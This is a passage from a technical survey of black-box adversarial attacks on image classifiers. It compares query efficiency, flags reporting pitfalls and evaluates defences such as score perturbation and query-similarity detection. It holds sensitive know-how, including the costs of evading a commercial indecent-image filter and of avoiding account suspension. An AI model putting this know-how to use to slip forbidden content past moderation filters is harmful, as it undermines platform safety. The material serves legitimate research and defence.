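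The search has to place the starting point very close to the boundary. In 150,528 dimensions, a random step is almost parallel to the boundary and moves the image toward it by only about 1/388 of the step's length. If the starting point is farther from the boundary than that, the model returns the same label for nearly all the copies, and the estimate is mostly noise. Under the paper's formula for the precision, each search takes about 26 halvings at this image size. At these settings, 20,000 queries are enough for about 40 rounds, and more than 90% of the queries go into the estimates.

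The table gives median distances for 100 ImageNet images on ResNet-50.

| Goal | Attack | 1,000 queries | 5,000 | 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted | Boundary Attack | 36.86 | 31.95 | 2.71 |
| Untargeted | OPT | 33.60 | 13.91 | 5.26 |
| Untargeted | HopSkipJump | 9.75 | 2.30 | 0.84 |
| Targeted | Boundary Attack | 87.49 | 82.91 | 40.92 |
| Targeted | OPT | 84.38 | 71.83 | 53.78 |
| Targeted | HopSkipJump | 71.99 | 38.79 | 10.95 |

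HopSkipJump uses all of its perturbed copies, whether or not they keep the correct label, while the Boundary Attack discards its failed steps. That is probably much of the reason HopSkipJump needs fewer queries.

Distances from different papers are not comparable. Here the Boundary Attack overtakes OPT by the 20,000th query and reaches a median distance of 2.71, while in the Sign-OPT paper its average distance was still 17.40 after 30,000 queries. Averages give more weight to difficult images than medians do, and the starting images probably differed too. Chen and colleagues began untargeted attacks by blending noise into the original image only until the label changed, which starts the attack closer to the original than pure noise does.

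Ma and colleagues ran HopSkipJump and Sign-OPT on the same 1,000 images, against both a convolutional network and a transformer. On both models, HopSkipJump was ahead at 1,000 and 2,000 queries, and Sign-OPT was ahead from 5,000 onwards.

### Adding a surrogate's gradient

As in attacks with scores, a surrogate model can supply a likely direction, but the attacker needs the gradient of the surrogate's boundary distance. That distance is found by binary search, which backpropagation can't pass through. Ma and colleagues instead find the distance λ₀ on the surrogate, hold it fixed, and differentiate the surrogate's margin at that distance with respect to θ, all without querying the target. If turning θ lowers the correct class's lead at distance λ₀, the point moves into the wrong-label region, so the boundary must be nearer in the new direction. They prove that the gradient of the margin is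 proportional to the gradient of the boundary distance.

Their simpler estimator, Prior-Sign-OPT, treats the surrogate's direction p as one more direction with a sign. An excellent prior then gets no more weight than a random direction. Prior-OPT instead adds up the signed random directions into a single vector, scales it to length 1 to get w, and measures only two slopes by binary search:

v = (slope along p) · p + (slope along w) · w.

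With several surrogates, each has one such term. The next table applies their formulas to the running example, with one surrogate and 200 directions in total.

| Cosine of prior and true gradient | Sign-OPT | Prior-Sign-OPT | Prior-OPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.022 | 0.022 | 0.024 |
| 0.1 | 0.022 | 0.029 | 0.102 |
| 0.5 | 0.022 | 0.054 | 0.500 |

By these formulas, a single prior improves the estimate when its cosine exceeds about 0.0015. This threshold doesn't include the queries used for the extra binary searches.

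Ma and colleagues tested their own attacks and 11 others on eight ImageNet classifiers. The table gives average distances for untargeted attacks on two of the classifiers, Inception-v4 and the vision transformer ViT. Both surrogates for Inception-v4 were convolutional. For ViT, the first surrogate was the convolutional ResNet-50 and the second was ConViT, another transformer.

| Target | Attack | 1,000 queries | 2,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 |
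|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v4 | Sign-OPT | 86.7 | 48.2 | 18.3 | 8.8 |
| Inception-v4 | Prior-OPT, one surrogate | 49.3 | 18.1 | 5.7 | 4.0 |
| Inception-v4 | Prior-OPT, two surrogates | 42.5 | 13.4 | 3.9 | 3.1 |
| ViT | Sign-OPT | 51.1 | 25.3 | 8.6 | 4.6 |
| ViT | Prior-OPT, ResNet-50 only | 42.8 | 22.7 | 8.8 | 5.2 |
| ViT | Prior-OPT, both surrogates | 26.5 | 11.3 | 4.9 | 3.6 |

On Inception-v4, Prior-OPT with one surrogate got closer to the original image in 5,000 queries than Sign-OPT did in 10,000, so it needed less than half as many queries. On ViT, using ResNet-50 as the only surrogate helped at first, but from 5,000 queries on the attack did slightly worse than plain Sign-OPT. Adding ConViT as a second surrogate fixed this, so the kind of surrogate matters.

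Surrogates helped targeted attacks less. After 20,000 queries on Inception-v4, Prior-OPT with two surrogates reached 18.0, worse than the 16.3 that Sign-OPT reached without any. The cruder Prior-Sign-OPT did best, at 10.8. Targeted attacks may be harder to help partly because a direction that leads to the target class in one model can lead to a different class in another. The attacker then has to aim the surrogate at a substitute class.

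### Momentum and fewer unknowns

*Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* (Xu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) changes the update rule and leaves the estimators largely alone. The attack keeps a running record of past updates, called momentum, and estimates the gradient at a point between the current direction and the one the momentum points toward. It is called ARS-OPT without surrogates and PARS-OPT with them. Some runs also drew the random directions from a 56 by 56 grid with three colours, which has 9,408 values instead of 268,203. The table gives average distances on Inception-v4.

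| Attack | Surrogates | Smaller space | Untargeted, 10,000 queries | Targeted, 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-OPT | None | No | 8.79 | 16.28 |
| ARS-OPT | None | No | 9.30 | 12.69 |
| Prior-OPT | Two | No | 3.12 | 17.98 |
| PARS-OPT | Two | No | 3.05 | 12.32 |
| QEBA | None | Yes | 3.66 | 9.25 |
| ARS-OPT | None | Yes | 3.92 | 7.38 |
| PARS-OPT | Two | Yes | 3.45 | 8.33 |

QEBA is a 2020 refinement of HopSkipJump that samples from a smaller space. Ma and colleagues did not include it among the 11 rivals in their comparison. Without a surrogate, QEBA came close to Prior-OPT with two surrogates. The best result for targeted attacks also came without surrogates, and adding them to the smaller space made the result worse. Shrinking the space helps for the same reason that tiles help an attacker who can see scores.

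Momentum made little difference to untargeted attacks on Inception-v4 but helped targeted ones. Surrogates helped most on CLIP, a model trained on images paired with captions. With a perturbation limit equivalent to about eight brightness steps per value, Sign-OPT succeeded on 19.4% of images after 10,000 queries, ARS-OPT on 30.7%, and PARS-OPT with two surrogates on 78.8%.

### Budgets of a few hundred queries

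With very few queries, the starting direction matters more than refining it. Liu and colleagues point out that conventional starting directions often lie far from the boundary and are hard to improve with fewer than 100 queries. *Hard-label based Small Query Black-box Adversarial Attack* uses a surrogate to guide its attack, SQBA, and reports about five times the success rate of competing attacks at budgets of 100 and 250 queries. In Ma and colleagues' runs on Inception-v4, with the same surrogate, SQBA led Prior-OPT after 1,000 queries (26.1 to 49.3, where lower is better) but trailed it after 10,000 (7.4 to 4.0).

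Attackers can also use fewer queries by skipping the exact binary search. *ADBA* (2024) compares two directions at a single trial distance. If only one fools the model at that distance, the attacker keeps it without finding the exact boundary in either direction.

Text attackers can't take small steps towards the decision boundary because they have to replace whole words. *LBA* (2026) describes how earlier attacks handled this. One evolved a population of altered texts, which took many queries and easily got stuck. TextHoaxer instead estimated gradients in word-embedding space. HQA-Attack tries one synonym at each position to predict which direction to search, rather than querying the whole list.

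### Labels and scores at the same limit

*BlackboxBench* (2023), as is usual, judges label-only attacks by distance and score attacks by success rate, so the two are hard to compare. Chen and colleagues' maximum-norm results allow a rough comparison. For untargeted attacks on ResNet-50, HopSkipJump's median change to the image was 0.057 after 1,000 queries and 0.017 after 5,000, so it fell below the customary limit of 0.05 somewhere in between. Square Attack, which uses scores, needed a median of 11 queries on a ResNet-50 at the same limit. The two experiments used different images, but that can't explain a gap of around a hundred times.

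Little of the gap between HopSkipJump and Square Attack seems to come from the missing scores. NES uses scores but, like HopSkipJump, searches along random directions with no spatial pattern, and it averaged 1,660 queries at the same limit on Inception v3. This average is only loosely comparable with HopSkipJump's result because the network is different, but it is what we would expect if the sign of a slope keeps 64% of its information. Square Attack's advantage over both comes mainly from proposing changes that suit images. Label-only attacks can also use a structured search. RayS, published in 2020, replaces gradient estimates with a hierarchical search over directions, though only for untargeted attacks under the maximum norm.

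For targeted attacks, HopSkipJump's median change was still 0.091 after 20,000 queries, well above the limit of 0.05. When the model returned scores, NES needed an average of 16,284 queries to get within that limit on Inception v3, and local search on blocks needed 7,485.

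## Measured query counts, deployed services and defences

HopSkipJump and Square Attack were hard to compare because one paper reported distances and the other success rates. Even papers that report query counts may summarise them differently, and the choice of summary can change which attack looks better.

### Ways to summarise the same runs

Suppose two attacks try the same five images with a budget of 1,000 queries per image. Attack A succeeds on three of them, after 100, 200 and 300 queries, and fails on the other two. Attack B succeeds on the same three after 80, 160 and 240 queries, and on the other two after 700 and 900.

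| Summary | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean over successes | 200 | 416 |
| Median over successes | 200 | 240 |
| Mean over images where both succeed | 200 | 160 |
| Success within 250 queries | 40% | 60% |
| Success within 1,000 queries | 60% | 100% |
| Mean with failures counted as 1,000 | 520 | 416 |

Attack B needs fewer queries than attack A on every image. Its mean and median query counts over successful attacks are higher only because they include two hard images on which attack A failed.

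Counting each failure as the full budget puts the attacks in the right order, but the mean then depends on the budget. If the budget were 10,000 and attack A still failed twice, its mean would be 4,120, while attack B's would stay at 416. The median over all five images, with failures ranked last, is 300 for attack A and 240 for attack B at either budget. The median can be used for any attack that succeeds on more than half of the images. A curve of success rate against the number of queries gives the most information, because readers can look up the success rate at the budget they care about.

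The same distortion appears in real experiments. When Tariolle and Yger made a version of Square Attack settle on one wrong label early, its success rate on ResNet-50 rose from 85% to 98%. The median over successes rose from 335 steps to 756, which makes the attack look slower, but the mean fell from 2,601 to 1,791. They attribute the higher median to hard images that the original version had failed on.

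### What moves the figures

*STROKE* (Gupta, Pandya and colleagues, 2026) counts each failed attack as having used the full query budget. The attack covers small parts of an image with coloured bars and limits the share of the image covered instead of the change to each pixel. The table shows how much the results depend on the set-up. Each later row changes one setting from the first, except that the attack with the 1% limit also used thinner bars and the targeted attack also used shorter ones.

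| Set-up, with a budget of 10,000 queries | Success | Average queries |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, untargeted, 2% of the image, bars of 24 by 2 pixels | 98.4% | 796 |
| Limit of 1% of the image | 92.8% | 1,469 |
| VGG-16 as the target model | 100% | 176 |
| Vision transformer as the target model | 95.2% | 1,131 |
| Targeted at a random wrong label | 43.0% | 7,544 |
| Bars of 6 by 6 pixels | 93.0% | 1,485 |
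| White bars only | 95.2% | 1,125 |

The average query count varies by a factor of more than six with the target model alone, and changing the shape of the bars, a tuning choice, nearly doubles it.

For targeted attacks, the average query count mainly reflects the budget, because more than half of the attempts failed and each failure added 10,000 queries to the total. With a budget of 5,000, the same attack averaged 4,335 queries.

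A model can also be robust to one kind of change and vulnerable to another. Two ResNet-50 networks trained to resist small pixel changes were easier to attack with bars than the ordinary network was. The attack succeeded on every image, averaging 381 queries against one network and 243 against the other.

Rerunning the code for older attacks may not reproduce their published figures. Gupta and colleagues took most of their rivals' results from an earlier paper, but reran one attack, which uses random search to place a patch on the image. With the patch limited to 1% of the image, the earlier paper reported an average of 2,175 queries and a success rate of 86.2% against a vision transformer. The rerun averaged 3,589 queries and succeeded 82.1% of the time.

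The limits in this comparison also differ slightly. The new attack stops adding bars once the average coverage across the batch of images reaches the limit. Easy images drop out early with little coverage, so hard images can receive more than the nominal 1% or 2%. This may explain some of its advantage over attacks that apply the limit to each image separately.

### Unequal knowledge

Suya and colleagues found a similar problem in their 2023 review. Papers often compared a new attack with older ones that assumed less knowledge of the target. The review sorts attacks by whether they can query the target, what each reply contains, how much relevant data the attacker has, and how closely that data resembles the target's training data. Attacks are directly comparable only if they match on all of these criteria.

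To test how much this matters, Suya and colleagues revisited ODS-RGF, a published attack that uses four surrogate models to choose directions. The ODS-RGF paper reported that it beat Square Attack, which uses no surrogates. Suya and colleagues gave Square Attack the same four surrogates in the simplest way they could. They first altered each image to fool the surrogates, then ran Square Attack only on the images that did not also fool the target.

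| Attack | Uses surrogates | Success | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square Attack | No | 100% | 2,317 |
| ODS-RGF | Yes | 97.7% | 1,242 |
| Square Attack after transfer | Yes | 100% | 117 |

The published attack had looked almost twice as efficient as Square Attack, but it needed more than ten times as many queries once Square Attack was given the same help. For the average to be as low as 117, most images must have needed hardly any queries after the transfer step, so that average depends on how closely the surrogates resemble the target.

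The review also found large gaps in what researchers had tested. Many commercial services return scores for only the top few classes, but just one of the surveyed attacks was designed for that case. Suya and colleagues adapted Square Attack to it and beat the existing method, but their version still mostly did worse than an attack that used only the label. An attacker with more information should never have to do worse, so query counts for this type of access probably reflect how little work has gone into it. None of the surveyed attacks addressed the case where an attacker has plenty of data that only partly resembles the target's training data, which the review describes as perhaps the most realistic one.

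Suya and colleagues recommend harder tests, such as targeted attacks and robust models, because nearly every attack succeeds in the easy ones. They also recommend reporting how long an attack runs on the attacker's own computer, since attacks with similar query counts can differ greatly in running time. In Gupta and colleagues' experiments on ResNet-50, their attack averaged 796 queries and took 0.22 seconds per image, while a rival called IMPACT averaged 839 queries and took 22.5 seconds.

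Later work has adopted some of this advice. BlackboxBench compared many attacks under common conditions, and its 2025 version ranked Square Attack as the strongest score-based attack. Researchers now often use Square Attack as the standard attack for testing defences. Reporting still varies. Tariolle and Yger plot success against query budget and count each failed attack as having used the full budget, while other papers from 2026 still average query counts over successful attacks only.

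### Attacks on commercial services

Almost all of these counts come from models running on the researchers' own computers. The best-known test on a commercial service is the 2018 attack by Ilyas and colleagues on Google Cloud Vision, which labels photographs.

The service was harder to attack than Inception v3, partly because it had thousands of labels and no published list of them. It also returned a different number of labels for different images, each with a confidence score. The scores did not add up to one and seemed to be neither probabilities nor the network's raw scores.

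Ilyas and colleagues chose a photograph of skiers and the target label "dog", which the service had not returned for that photograph. They started from a picture of a dog and moved it towards the skiing photograph while keeping "dog" among the returned labels, using NES to estimate gradients from that label's score. The final image looked like the skiers, but the service labelled it "dog" with a score of 91%. It also returned "snow" at 84% and "winter" at 67%, so some of its labels still matched the scene.

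The paper shows one image and gives no query count for it. The closest laboratory figure is the median of 49,624 queries on Inception v3 when each reply contained only the top score. That experiment used a perturbation limit of 0.05, while the attack on Google's service used 0.1, so the two are not equivalent. A single success proves that an attack on such a service was possible in 2018, but readers can't tell how often it would succeed or how many queries it would usually need, because they don't know how many images or settings the researchers tried.

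Other early tests relied on surrogates. Ilyas and colleagues describe attacks by Papernot and colleagues on services from Google, Amazon and MetaMind, in which the attackers trained a surrogate on the service's replies. The Google service was a tool for training a model on the customer's own data, and the researchers had trained it on small datasets such as handwritten digits, so its weakness is little evidence about a large model trained by Google. Other attackers altered images to fool several ImageNet models and sent them to Clarifai, a company that sells image recognition. Preparing the images took no queries, but only 18% of the targeted ones worked.

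More recently, Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, used label-only attacks to evade a commercial detector of indecent images. Hiding a service's scores therefore does not make it safe from query-based attacks.

### Price, delay and rate limits

In 2018, Clarifai charged at least $2.40 per 1,000 predictions after the first 2,500. The next table applies that price to some of the laboratory counts, ignoring the initial allowance. It also assumes that replies arrive one at a time and take 0.2 seconds each. The last column uses the social network X's limit of 2,400 posts a day, which *Rewriting the Budget* (Salmani, Abdollahpoorrostam and Moosavi-Dezfooli, 2025) gives as an example of a rate limit.

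| Attack on Inception v3 | Queries | Price | Time | Days at 2,400 a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square Attack, untargeted | 197 (mean) | $0.47 | 39 seconds | Less than 1 |
| NES, targeted, all scores | 11,550 (median) | $28 | 39 minutes | 5 |
| NES, targeted, top score only | 49,624 (median) | $119 | 2.8 hours | 21 |
| NES, targeted, label only | 2.7 million (median) | $6,480 | 6 days | 1,125 |

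Cost alone would have stopped few attackers, except in the last row of the table. Rate limits become an obstacle sooner, especially for an attacker who has many images to alter. The table combines results from different services under different conditions, so it gives only a sense of scale.

### Queries that raise a flag

A customer who pays for image labels usually pays the same for every picture. On a platform that filters its users' uploads, some queries cost much more than others. Suppose someone wants to post a forbidden image. Each altered version that the filter still recognises counts as a violation and may lead to a warning, a suspension or a ban. Debenedetti and colleagues write the total cost as

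cost = Q_total · c₀ + Q_flagged · c_flagged,

where c₀ is the small cost of any query and c_flagged is the much larger extra cost of a query that raises a flag.

They measured both counts for label-only attacks on a ResNet-50. Since ImageNet has no forbidden images, they treated each image's original class as the one that raises a flag. The table gives the median number of queries needed to reduce the median change to a fixed size.

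| Attack | Limit on | All queries | Flagged queries | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT | Euclidean distance | 9,731 | 4,975 | 51% |
| Boundary Attack | Euclidean distance | 4,555 | 3,843 | 84% |
| Sign-OPT | Euclidean distance | 2,873 | 1,528 | 53% |
| HopSkipJump | Euclidean distance | 1,752 | 953 | 54% |
| RayS | Maximum norm | 328 | 244 | 74% |

At least half of the queries raised a flag in every case. These attacks probe the decision boundary by testing points on both sides of it, and every point on the original side raises a flag. If a flagged query counts 100 times as much as an ordinary one, flagged queries make up 98% of HopSkipJump's weighted query total.

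Salmani and colleagues estimate that X suspends an account after about 5 to 10 violations. If half of all queries were flagged, an attacker would lose the account after about 20 posts, long before reaching the daily limit of 2,400. HopSkipJump's 953 flags for one image would get about 95 accounts suspended.

Attacks that use scores would do no better against such a filter. An untargeted attack stops when the label changes, so the filter would flag every query before the last. Square Attack would raise 196 flags at its average of 197 queries and 23 at its median of 24.

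Unflagged queries can still make an attack impractical. Salmani and colleagues note that some attacks designed to avoid being flagged send around a million unflagged queries for every hundred flagged ones. At 2,400 posts a day, one account would need more than 400 days to send a million queries. Debenedetti and colleagues therefore recommend that papers report both counts, so that readers can weigh them for their own system.

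### Adding noise to the replies

A service can also make each query less informative, most simply by adding random noise to the image before classifying it or to the scores afterwards. The noise obscures the small score differences that an attacker measures. The lower bounds for noisy replies imply that the number of queries needed grows in proportion to the variance of the noise.

The noise also affects ordinary users, because it sometimes changes the answer. Fu, Guo and Luo (2026), in *Dashed Line Defense*, tested input noise on 1,000 ImageNet images that a WideResNet-50 had classified correctly. With no attack, the network got 2.6% of them wrong at the lower noise level and 4.2% at the higher one.

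Other defences alter the scores without changing which class scores highest, so users who need only the label are unaffected. Attackers who adapt to such defences recover some of their effectiveness, so the results below include tests with adapted attacks.

### Dashed Line Defense

Square Attack tries to push the margin between the highest score and the next highest below zero. The defence by Fu and colleagues changes the margin that the model returns, so an attacker cannot rely on it to infer the true margin.

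It divides the range of margins into intervals of length τ. Let m be the true margin and b the lower end of its interval. The service returns one of two values:

upper branch: b + hτ + (1 − h)(m − b)

lower branch: b + hτ − h(m − b)

When the true margin falls, the returned margin falls on the upper branch and rises on the lower branch. The defence cuts each interval into narrow strips and switches branches from one strip to the next. The experiments used τ = 6, h = 0.3 and 50 strips per interval.

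| True margin | Branch | Returned margin |
|---|---|---|
| 5.0 | Lower | 0.30 |
| 4.9 | Upper | 5.23 |
| 4.0 | Lower | 0.60 |

Suppose the attacker's current image has a true margin of 5.0 and a returned margin of 0.30. A change that lowers the true margin to 4.9 raises the returned margin to 5.23, so it looks much worse to the attacker. A change that lowers the true margin to 4.0 also looks worse. An attacker who keeps only apparent improvements rejects both changes.

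Fu and colleagues tested the defence on 1,000 correctly classified ImageNet images, using Square Attack with ε = 0.05 and a budget of 2,500 queries. The table gives the percentage of images that each network still classified correctly. "Adapted" means the version of the attack that lowered the defended network's accuracy the most.

| Network | No defence, standard attack | Defended, standard attack | Defended, adapted attack | No defence, same adapted attack |
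|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-50 | 1.6 | 72.3 | 60.9 | 58.1 |
| RegNet-Y | 3.1 | 76.4 | 66.3 | 61.5 |
| MaxViT-T | 15.1 | 91.0 | 81.4 | 78.0 |

Against the most damaging attack tested on each defence, the WideResNet-50 kept 60.9% accuracy with this defence and 53.1% with the higher level of input noise. It kept only 36.8% with the wave-shaped version of Adversarial Attack on Attackers (AAA), an earlier defence that alters scores.

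The last column of the table weakens the case for the defence. The adapted attack was poor even against the undefended WideResNet-50, which stayed 58.1% accurate. The defended network's 60.9% accuracy may therefore be due more to the weak attack than to the defence, and a better adapted attack might reduce it much further.

Fu and colleagues also prove that a standard attack is very unlikely to succeed against a randomised version of the defence, even with unlimited queries. For example, if no step changes any score by more than 0.25, their formula limits the chance of success to about 1 in 2,000. Yet Square Attack succeeded on 28% of images against the defended WideResNet-50. The proof assumes small steps and an original margin of at least τ, but Square Attack takes large steps, and some images probably start with a smaller margin.

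The defence needs almost no extra computation and never changes the label, but it can badly distort the model's confidence. If the scores are the network's raw outputs, a margin of 5.0 means that the model assigns the top class about 148 times the probability of the next. The service might instead return a margin of 0.30, which reduces that ratio to 1.35. This would matter to a user who sends uncertain cases to a person for review.

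### Gradient confusion

The method of Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion*, uses the model's own gradient to choose misleading scores. Let f be the true margin between the two most likely classes, and f̃ the margin that the attacker sees. For each image, the service looks for probabilities p̃ that

minimise ⟨∇f, ∇f̃⟩ subject to ‖p − p̃‖₁ ≤ ξ,

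where p holds the true probabilities and ξ limits the total change to them. A small or negative inner product means that the slopes an attacker measures point away from the direction that would fool the model. The exact problem is too hard to solve for every query, so the service solves an approximation and then corrects the result if the top class has changed.

Javeri and colleagues tested the defence with a budget of 1,000 queries. Their averages include only successful attacks, which understates how many queries it takes to attack the defended model. The last two columns of the table correct for this by counting each failure as 1,000 queries. All rows are for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

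| Attack | Success, no defence | Success, defended | Mean over successes, no defence | Mean over successes, defended | Failures as 1,000, no defence | Failures as 1,000, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square Attack, Euclidean | 87.8% | 4.2% | 466 | 21 | 532 | 959 |
| Square Attack, maximum norm | 99.4% | 30.7% | 112 | 11 | 118 | 696 |
| SignHunter, maximum norm | 99.0% | 14.5% | 230 | 72 | 238 | 865 |
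| Bandits, maximum norm | 98.0% | 28.1% | 186 | 99 | 202 | 747 |

In the first row, the mean query count for successful attacks falls from 466 to 21 with the defence, even though nearly all the attacks failed, because the few that still succeeded did so almost at once. The budget of 1,000 queries is also low, so the experiment can't distinguish attacks the defence stopped from those it only delayed.

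On ImageNet, gradient confusion lowered Square Attack's success rate against a vision transformer from 97.9% to 33.8% under the maximum norm. AAA lowered it further, to 26.7%. In a separate test on the same type of network, adapted attacks succeeded on up to 30.1% of images with gradient confusion and 40.5% with AAA. The 30.1% is below the ordinary attack's 33.8%, so the adapted attacks again seem too weak to establish a worst case.

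It is also unclear why the defence works so well. Over 100 steps of Square Attack on CIFAR-10 images, the apparent gradient was on average only 25 to 28 degrees away from the true one. According to the paper's theorem, an angle of 27 degrees guarantees that small random steps mislead the attacker at least 15% of the time, which would slow an attack but hardly stop it. An attacker who estimated the gradient would still follow a direction whose cosine similarity to the true one is about 0.9, and attacks can succeed with much worse estimates. The service solves a separate problem for each image, so the returned scores may also jump between similar images, and those jumps may mislead the attacker more than the angle does.

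The defence did not change the model's accuracy, but it altered the probabilities more than competing defences did. Across 1,000 ImageNet images, the absolute changes to the probabilities added up to an average of 0.58 per image, compared with 0.28 for AAA and 0.11 for input noise. A total of 0.58 means that 29 percentage points moved from some classes to others. It also exceeds the limit ξ of 0.5, perhaps because the service rescales the probabilities after solving the problem. Computing the gradients adds about 15% to the time per reply.

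Neither defence affects an attacker who uses only the labels, because neither changes them. At best, the defences reduce score access to label-only access. Going by the earlier comparison of HopSkipJump with Square Attack, that can make an untargeted attack need perhaps a hundred times as many queries, but it can't prevent the attack.

### Detecting runs of similar queries

A service can also look for the attack, because long runs of nearly identical images are unusual. With ε at 0.05, any two images in the same attack differ by at most 0.1 in any pixel value. The service can store a compact fingerprint of each recent query, compare new queries with them, and block an account that sends too many close matches.

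This detection also works against label-only attacks, because it doesn't depend on what the service returns. Fu and colleagues note that detection limits the number of queries an attacker can make, so saving queries becomes more important than saving time. An attack that needs 20 queries may finish before the service has found enough matches to detect it, while one that needs 5,000 gives the service many chances to do so.

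The service has to keep some record of users' past queries and search it for every new one, which takes memory and time. It also has to set a similarity threshold. Frames from one video, or several edits of the same photograph, can look much like an attack, so a threshold strict enough to stop more attacks would also block some honest users.
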